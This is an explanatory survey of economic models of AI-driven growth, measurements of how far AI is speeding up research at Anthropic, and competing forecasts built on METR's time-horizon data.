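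The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is unrealistic, but the simulated growth before that point is still informative. The simulation begins in 2020 at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual long-run US rate, so its dates are too early for the real economy.

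In the baseline version, whether growth explodes depends on Φ, which measures how strongly extra output leads to more ideas, more automation and still more output. Growth is hyperbolic if Φ is above 1, but settles at a steady rate of Φ*n*/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where *n* is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ = 2.06 for the computer case and 0.95 for the historical case. With population growing by 1 percent a year, growth in the historical case would eventually reach 0.95 × 1/0.05 = 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time.

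Weak links also delay the explosion in the computer case. A simple hyperbolic equation with the same Φ and initial growth rate *g* reaches infinity after 1/((Φ − 1)*g*) = 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years, while the full model takes about 40 years.

The historical value of Φ is so close to 1 that small corrections could change the long-run result. The March draft assumes that capital's share of income settles at 0.36, but its formula and printed parameters give 0.41. That higher share would raise Φ to about 1.14 and make the historical case explosive too. The simulated share does stay near 0.36, so one of the printed parameters may be out of date. The next few decades would look much the same with either share.

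### Newer versions of the model

These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026, and Jones has presented newer ones since. The results for slow growth have been fairly stable. Income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in his February slides, 13 percent in the March draft and 15 percent in his May slides. Growth in the faster simulation, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", is now about 7 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, up from 6 and nearly 10 percent in the March draft.

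Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a different model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September. They compare three scenarios to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. They treat tasks as weak links with σ = 0.5 and assume that AI affects only cognitive work. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year.

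That is much faster than anything in the historical simulation, even though the economy still has weak links. These weak links limit how high output can go while some tasks remain slow, but output can approach that limit quickly. If the limit is ten times the starting level, output would have to grow by an average of 12 percent a year to reach it in 20 years.

Output approaches the limit at a speed that depends on how widely firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of the tasks people do, firms use it for 40 percent of those, and it cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income. The direct gain in productivity is roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because the economy also adds capital.

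Faster research contributes little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because extra research takes years to accumulate and still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues leave out some feedback between research and automation and say their estimate is probably too low.

### Can innovation remove the bottleneck?

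In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model treats new ideas as a single stock that improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back.

Amdahl's law shows how much more valuable speeding up a slow step can become as the other steps get faster. If the slow step takes 10 percent of a job's time, doubling its speed makes the whole job only 5 percent faster. Once the other steps take almost no time, doubling its speed doubles the speed of the whole job, a gain about 20 times as large.

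But companies have long had this incentive, since anyone who can replace expensive labour can profit from it. The historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes the resulting innovation. The objection therefore requires a reason to expect that targeting bottlenecks will work better than it has in the past. Cheap AI researchers could be one, if the slow parts are slow because too little research goes into them.

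The model in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) helps to show when that would work. It describes a product made of many components, where changing one component means also changing the *d* − 1 others that depend on it. An innovator tries random new costs for this cluster of *d* components and keeps them only if their total is lower than before.

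Suppose the cluster's cost has fallen to a low level *C*, and each new cost is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that *d* such numbers add up to less than *C* is proportional to *C*^*d*. A successful attempt saves an amount proportional to *C*. The expected saving per attempt is therefore proportional to *C*^(*d* + 1), and after *m* attempts

*C* is proportional to *m*^(−1/*d*).

Ten times as many attempts cut the cost of a component that stands alone (*d* = 1) by 90 percent, but cut the cost of one tied to two others (*d* = 3) by only 54 percent. In a product with both kinds, the cluster of tied components eventually determines how fast the total cost falls. If the standalone component and the cluster both start at a cost of 1, then after 1,000 attempts at each, the standalone component costs about 0.001 and the cluster about 0.1, which is 99 percent of the total. McNerney and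 colleagues found that when components differ in how many others they depend on, a few can become bottlenecks for the whole technology. Progress may then come in jumps separated by long periods without improvement.

A hard component in this model slows improvement without stopping it. If attempts grow by 20 percent a year, the cost of a stand-alone component falls by 17 percent a year and the cost of the hard cluster by 6 percent. Both declines are exponential. This limit is less severe than the one in Amdahl's law, where the slow part never improves.

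In this model, Coey's objection also holds only in part. Moving all research to the hard cluster multiplies the attempts on it by a fixed factor, so its cost drops once and then falls at the old rate. With *d* = 3, ten times as many attempts would cut the cost by about half, and a thousandfold increase, perhaps from AI researchers, would cut it tenfold. To make the cost fall faster permanently, engineers would have to redesign the product so that the component depends on fewer others, or keep raising the growth rate of attempts. However, the model assumes blind trial and error, and researchers who understand a problem can do better.

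### Can AI workers replace the scarce labour?

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows with investment in AI. Human labour is scarce because the population grows slowly. If companies could build digital workers, the main constraint on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would weaken.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They ask whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. One of their main reasons for thinking it could is that an AI workforce can grow along with the economy. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and ideas. Production bottlenecks are among the nine counterarguments they examine.

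The strength of this objection depends on which tasks the AI workers can do. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely within a task, so a billion AI workers who can do only office work would be another case of infinite automation for a third or half of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the simple formula gives a gain of well under a doubling, however many of these workers there are. AI workers who could do every necessary task would match Jones and Tonetti's full-automation version, in which growth explodes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks AI workers will be able to do and when, and physical work is the hardest part of it.

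The blog Bayesian Investor takes this position in a response to Jones. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match typical human workers by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks hardly matters once people are no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In the blog's view, machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

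Other limits would remain even with such robots. Energy is likely to be one, according to the blog, and Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. We can't tell from estimates of σ between human and machine tasks whether these limits would bind soon or only after output has grown many times over.

### How certain is the elasticity?

No one has directly measured σ between tasks for an economy with advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers overall. One review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. σ between tasks should be lower than these numbers, because they also reflect firms' ability to move a task from a worker to a machine. That supports a low σ, but Korinek and colleagues note that estimates fall both below and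 above one, depending in part on how researchers define the tasks or occupations.

A somewhat higher σ would matter. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ in terms of the growth rate of total output (3 percent), the rate at which people improve (0.5 percent) and the automation rate (1.7 percent):

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ))/3.

This gives about 0.9 for σ = 0.2, 1.0 for σ = 0.3 and 1.3 for σ = 0.5. At the value that Korinek and colleagues use, even the historical rate of automation would eventually lead to explosive growth, but this could take a long time. With a Φ of 2, the computer case takes about 40 years to explode.

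Coey also doubts the parameters for research. AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier results, and to choose which hypotheses to test. One parameter in Jones and Tonetti's model, set at −2, governs how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the stock of ideas grows. If AI raised it to −1, Φ would be 50% larger, rising from 0.95 to about 1.4 in the historical case. Coey suggests this could happen but has no measurements showing that it does. He also concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them into a working model.

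He also suggests that people and AI may do the bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task belongs to one or the other, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. If AI helps people with the slowest tasks, the model is too pessimistic. There is little historical support for this idea, because the baseline that includes people's own improvement was close to zero in most sectors. But that result relies on the same ChatGPT estimates as their other measurements.

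### Does the past describe AI?

The strongest historical evidence for slow change is that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without a lasting change in that rate. Jones also says a pocket device now has about 100 million times as many transistors as were available in the early 1970s, yet people's productivity has grown by nowhere near that much. He gives radiologists as a smaller example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

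Each of these technologies took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Bayesian Investor argues that AI has been different since it began to transfer what it learns from one task to another, and that this change is too recent to show in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. This is a fair criticism of forecasts based only on the historical rate, but it doesn't show that the new rate will be fast enough to remove the human bottleneck by 2030.

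Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If that share kept falling at its historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would reach 5 percent around 2100. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would reach 5 percent in the mid-2050s. For the share to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 20 times the historical rate.

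GDP would be slow to show which of these rates is right, because the gains stay small while the slowest tasks still limit output. The share of human tasks that machines take over each year would show it much sooner. Even crude measurements would detect a change from 1.7 percent to 30 percent within a year or two, as long as they covered physical work as well as office work.

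## Early signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Nobody tracks how fast machines are taking over tasks across the whole economy, but Anthropic publishes such figures for its own work. They are a good test of both premises. Some parts of AI research have sped up greatly and others only a little, and one of Anthropic's main measures was close to zero as recently as February 2026.

### Anthropic's figures for code and research

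Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from a securities filing, as reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports what share of the lines of code that engineers merge into the company's main codebase was written by Claude. That share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

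Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's research and development AI leads. Based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, it puts the share that Claude led under human supervision at less than 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Growing from 1 to 26 percent takes 4.7 doublings, and the actual number was higher because the share started below 1 percent. The share therefore doubled, on average, at least once every 39 days or so.

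In February, people still led more than 99 percent of Anthropic's research, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that AI led essentially none of it. Exponential growth can look like no progress at first, so that conclusion would have been a poor guide to August, when Claude led 26 percent. But 26 percent is less than two doublings from the maximum of 100 percent, so growth at the same pace could have continued only until about November, when Claude would have led all of the research.

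The forecast for February 2027 depends on the scale used to extrapolate. The share reaches 51 percent if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but 92 percent if it rises steadily in log-odds from a starting value of 1 percent.

### Fast steps and slow steps

Claude has improved most at work with a clear goal and a quick way to check results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gains depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that real training runs are 52 times as fast.

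In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

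Research judgement has improved less. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive direction, and had a Claude model judge whether the next step another model suggested was better than the researchers' choice. The best model of November 2025 suggested a better step 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

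Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company recognises this as an example of Amdahl's law. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, even instant coding would let them finish the same mix of work only twice as fast.

To produce 45 times as much code, engineers must therefore also be producing code they would not have written before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company had not assigned anyone to it, which suggests the company did not think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

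If Claude did its 26 percent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller because Claude's own work takes time and people have to supervise it.

### What eight times as much code is worth

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to convert the eightfold rise in code into research progress by estimating "researcher uplift" (METR, 2026). An uplift of two means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

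Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only the coding. He also assumed that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Let *c* be the speed-up per hour of coding and σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. The uplift is then

*U* = (0.5 + 0.5*c*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

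Anthropic reported the rise in total code, *M*, instead of *c*. The two differ because researchers change how much time they spend coding when it becomes faster. The best choice is to spend a share 0.5(*c*/*U*)^(σ − 1) of their time on it. Multiplying that share by *c* and dividing by the original 0.5 gives

*M* = *c*^σ × *U*^(1 − σ).

When σ is one, *M* equals *c* and the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83. Solving the two equations for other values of σ gives almost the same uplift.

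| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time on it as it gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could explain eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the conditions in the top row implausible and thinks σ is probably above 0.5. Coding would then be less of a weak link in AI research than tasks are in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, where σ is 0.3.

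A sceptic can use this argument to conclude that much of the extra code must be worth little. If coding can't easily substitute for other research work, researchers could not have found good uses for eight times as much code.

The agreement between the rows is also a coincidence that occurs with eight times as much code. With 45 times as much, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 for σ = 0.5, 6.7 for σ = 1 and 12.2 for σ = 2. The newer figure is therefore much less informative about research than the older one, even if both count code in the same way.

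Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed about how far to trust the result. In an earlier METR experiment, developers using AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code and an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would give 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Researchers may also spend more time coding simply because AI has made it more fun.

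Kwa considers an uplift of about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. He thinks it would be below two only if one or more of these problems had very large effects.

Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

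### Timing developers and asking them

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of valuing lines of code. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer (METR, 2026). The developers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

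A single trial can't show how AI affects developers in general. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumed that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from tasks taking 55 percent less time to tasks taking nearly three times as long, even if the AI stayed the same. The 2025 result is also out of date, because the tools have changed so much since then.

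METR started a new experiment, but by February 2026 it no longer considered the data reliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. If the developers who gain the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the experiment underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results contained some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

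Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but their results are less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. This is more than the gain in value because people also use AI for less valuable work.

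Anthropic's own research staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when the median estimate among 130 of them was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate their gains. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, to be weak evidence, and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for an outside group to survey or interview the staff instead.

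### METR's independent assessment

METR, an outside group, worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

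METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

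| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate including all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The choice of tests may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the high end of Epoch AI's index.

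Anthropic's index is weaker evidence of acceleration than its confidence interval suggests, because the bend in the trend could be larger or smaller on a different scale. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He acknowledges that one could argue for that possibility from the public models alone.

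METR's researchers guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), they also noted that the gains might be limited to tasks a program or a language model can grade. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. Claude had therefore not taken over all of the company's research by November, although the doubling of its research share implied that it would.

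Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

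These measurements may become less precise because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks. METR had the same difficulty with public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

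If experiments need scarce computing power, faster researchers will eventually spend most of their time waiting for results. How soon that happens depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to find out how much faster researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve through better algorithms as well as more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the acceleration. Let *w* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms and *m* the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. For overall progress to double,

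(1 − *w*) + *wm* = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*w*.

This gives 2.5 if algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress and 3 if they supplied half, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up itself is uncertain. She also assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold therefore requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

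Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find as research advances, which brings her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Both figures are far above Kwa's 2.5, but his estimate covers only coding agents in the second quarter, while Cotra's covers all uses of AI in the autumn.

Her square-root formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at one. If σ is below one, Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite automation gives the limit on what infinitely fast researchers could achieve. When labour's share is half, that limit is a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

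| σ between labour and computing power | Greatest possible speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 1 | no limit |

Faster labour alone could produce a 2.5-fold speed-up only if σ were above 0.57. If METR's estimate is right, it is therefore evidence against the most severe computing bottleneck, unless Anthropic also expanded its experimental computing power faster than before. A milder bottleneck is still possible. At σ = 0.7, researchers would have to work about 11 times as fast to produce a 2.5-fold speed-up, and progress could then at most double in speed again.

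Direct estimates of σ differ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies. They found that computing power and labour substitute for each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for experiments becoming larger as the leading models grow. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, which need less computing power as algorithms improve, or have to test ideas at nearly full size.

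*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. Anthropic's own account is more consistent with a limit, since it describes large-scale research progress as depending mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast.

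### The AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts

METR's estimate soon changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid automation, had been revising its dates throughout the year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Measured progress was still slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

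In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed its forecast dates only slightly but adopted a new method. It subtracted one from the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, then extrapolated the remainder. A speed-up of one means that AI makes no difference, so the excess over one is the part that can grow exponentially. This excess is easy to overlook at first, like a small doubling quantity added to a large constant.

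Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a log scale, AI's contribution is about the same (2^0.8 = 1.74). That put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4 percent.

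The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

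| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. The last method depends on self-reports, and similar self-reports were too high in METR's 2025 trial. The two methods that use Anthropic's automation levels and staff reports also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

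The earliest date is especially sensitive to METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs in which AI's contribution reached 1.7, although METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put that contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Because 1.7 was so unlikely under the model, the remaining runs are extreme cases. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecasts moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in most of those that met only the first. They acknowledge that the result exposed a fault in their model and have not yet found a firm explanation for it.

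## Competing curves for the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts of AI progress depend on which curve the forecaster extends. Between early 2025 and late 2026, researchers looking at largely the same METR time-horizon measurements disagreed about whether growth was steadily exponential, accelerating, or already slowing. Some of these interpretations have since been tested against newer models.

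### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds or less, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

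Skilled professionals then made more than 800 attempts at most of the tasks, taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours has a length of two hours. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the tasks.

Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fitted its logistic formula for the chance of success and found the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. That length is the model's time horizon, *h*.

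Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

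The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, the line on the log scale moves up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

A November 2026 reanalysis supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which remains untested, the long tasks would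 look shorter than they are and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

### The seven-month doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is about 11.7 doublings. The horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter, but its doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

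METR also compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A straight line was unlikely to fit data that covered so many doublings. The horizon rose by about five minutes in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and by more than an hour and a half in the next two years.

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* suggests that the case against superexponential growth was weaker. Some signs already indicated that doubling times were getting shorter. o3 was well above the long-run trend, and Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024.

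METR rejected a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. It also warned that when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as METR had calculated from the old tasks with models up to late 2025, but the doubling time for recent models became noticeably shorter.

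| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon reaches one work month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks in November 2025. A work month is 167 hours. The three dates differ by 17 months only because the fitted lines start in different years.

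The new tasks made the recent trend steeper because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The doubling time implied by these two models alone fell from about 159 days to about 109.

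METR considers the new set of tasks an improvement, but thinks it probably has a somewhat different mix of difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which overlaps the old tasks' interval of 129 to 211 days.

Researchers had already noticed the acceleration on the old tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded in August 2025 that progress was probably only a little faster than before.

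### A curve that had already bent

Six months later, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from much the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest growth was already over.

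Ge and colleagues objected that METR had dismissed the logistic curve too quickly. Kwa and colleagues had reported that the curve's inflection point lay far in the future, but had not shown the fit. Ge and colleagues thought that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, and that the difference mattered because people choose careers and governments make policy based on such forecasts.

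The horizon in June 2025 was about 100 minutes, so a curve that was halfway to its ceiling then would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compared how closely several curves fit the 15 horizons and reported the mean squared errors. The table gives their square roots, which are typical errors in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 5 |
| Base and reasoning abilities, both logistic | 14 |
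| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Base and reasoning abilities, both flexible splines | 23 |
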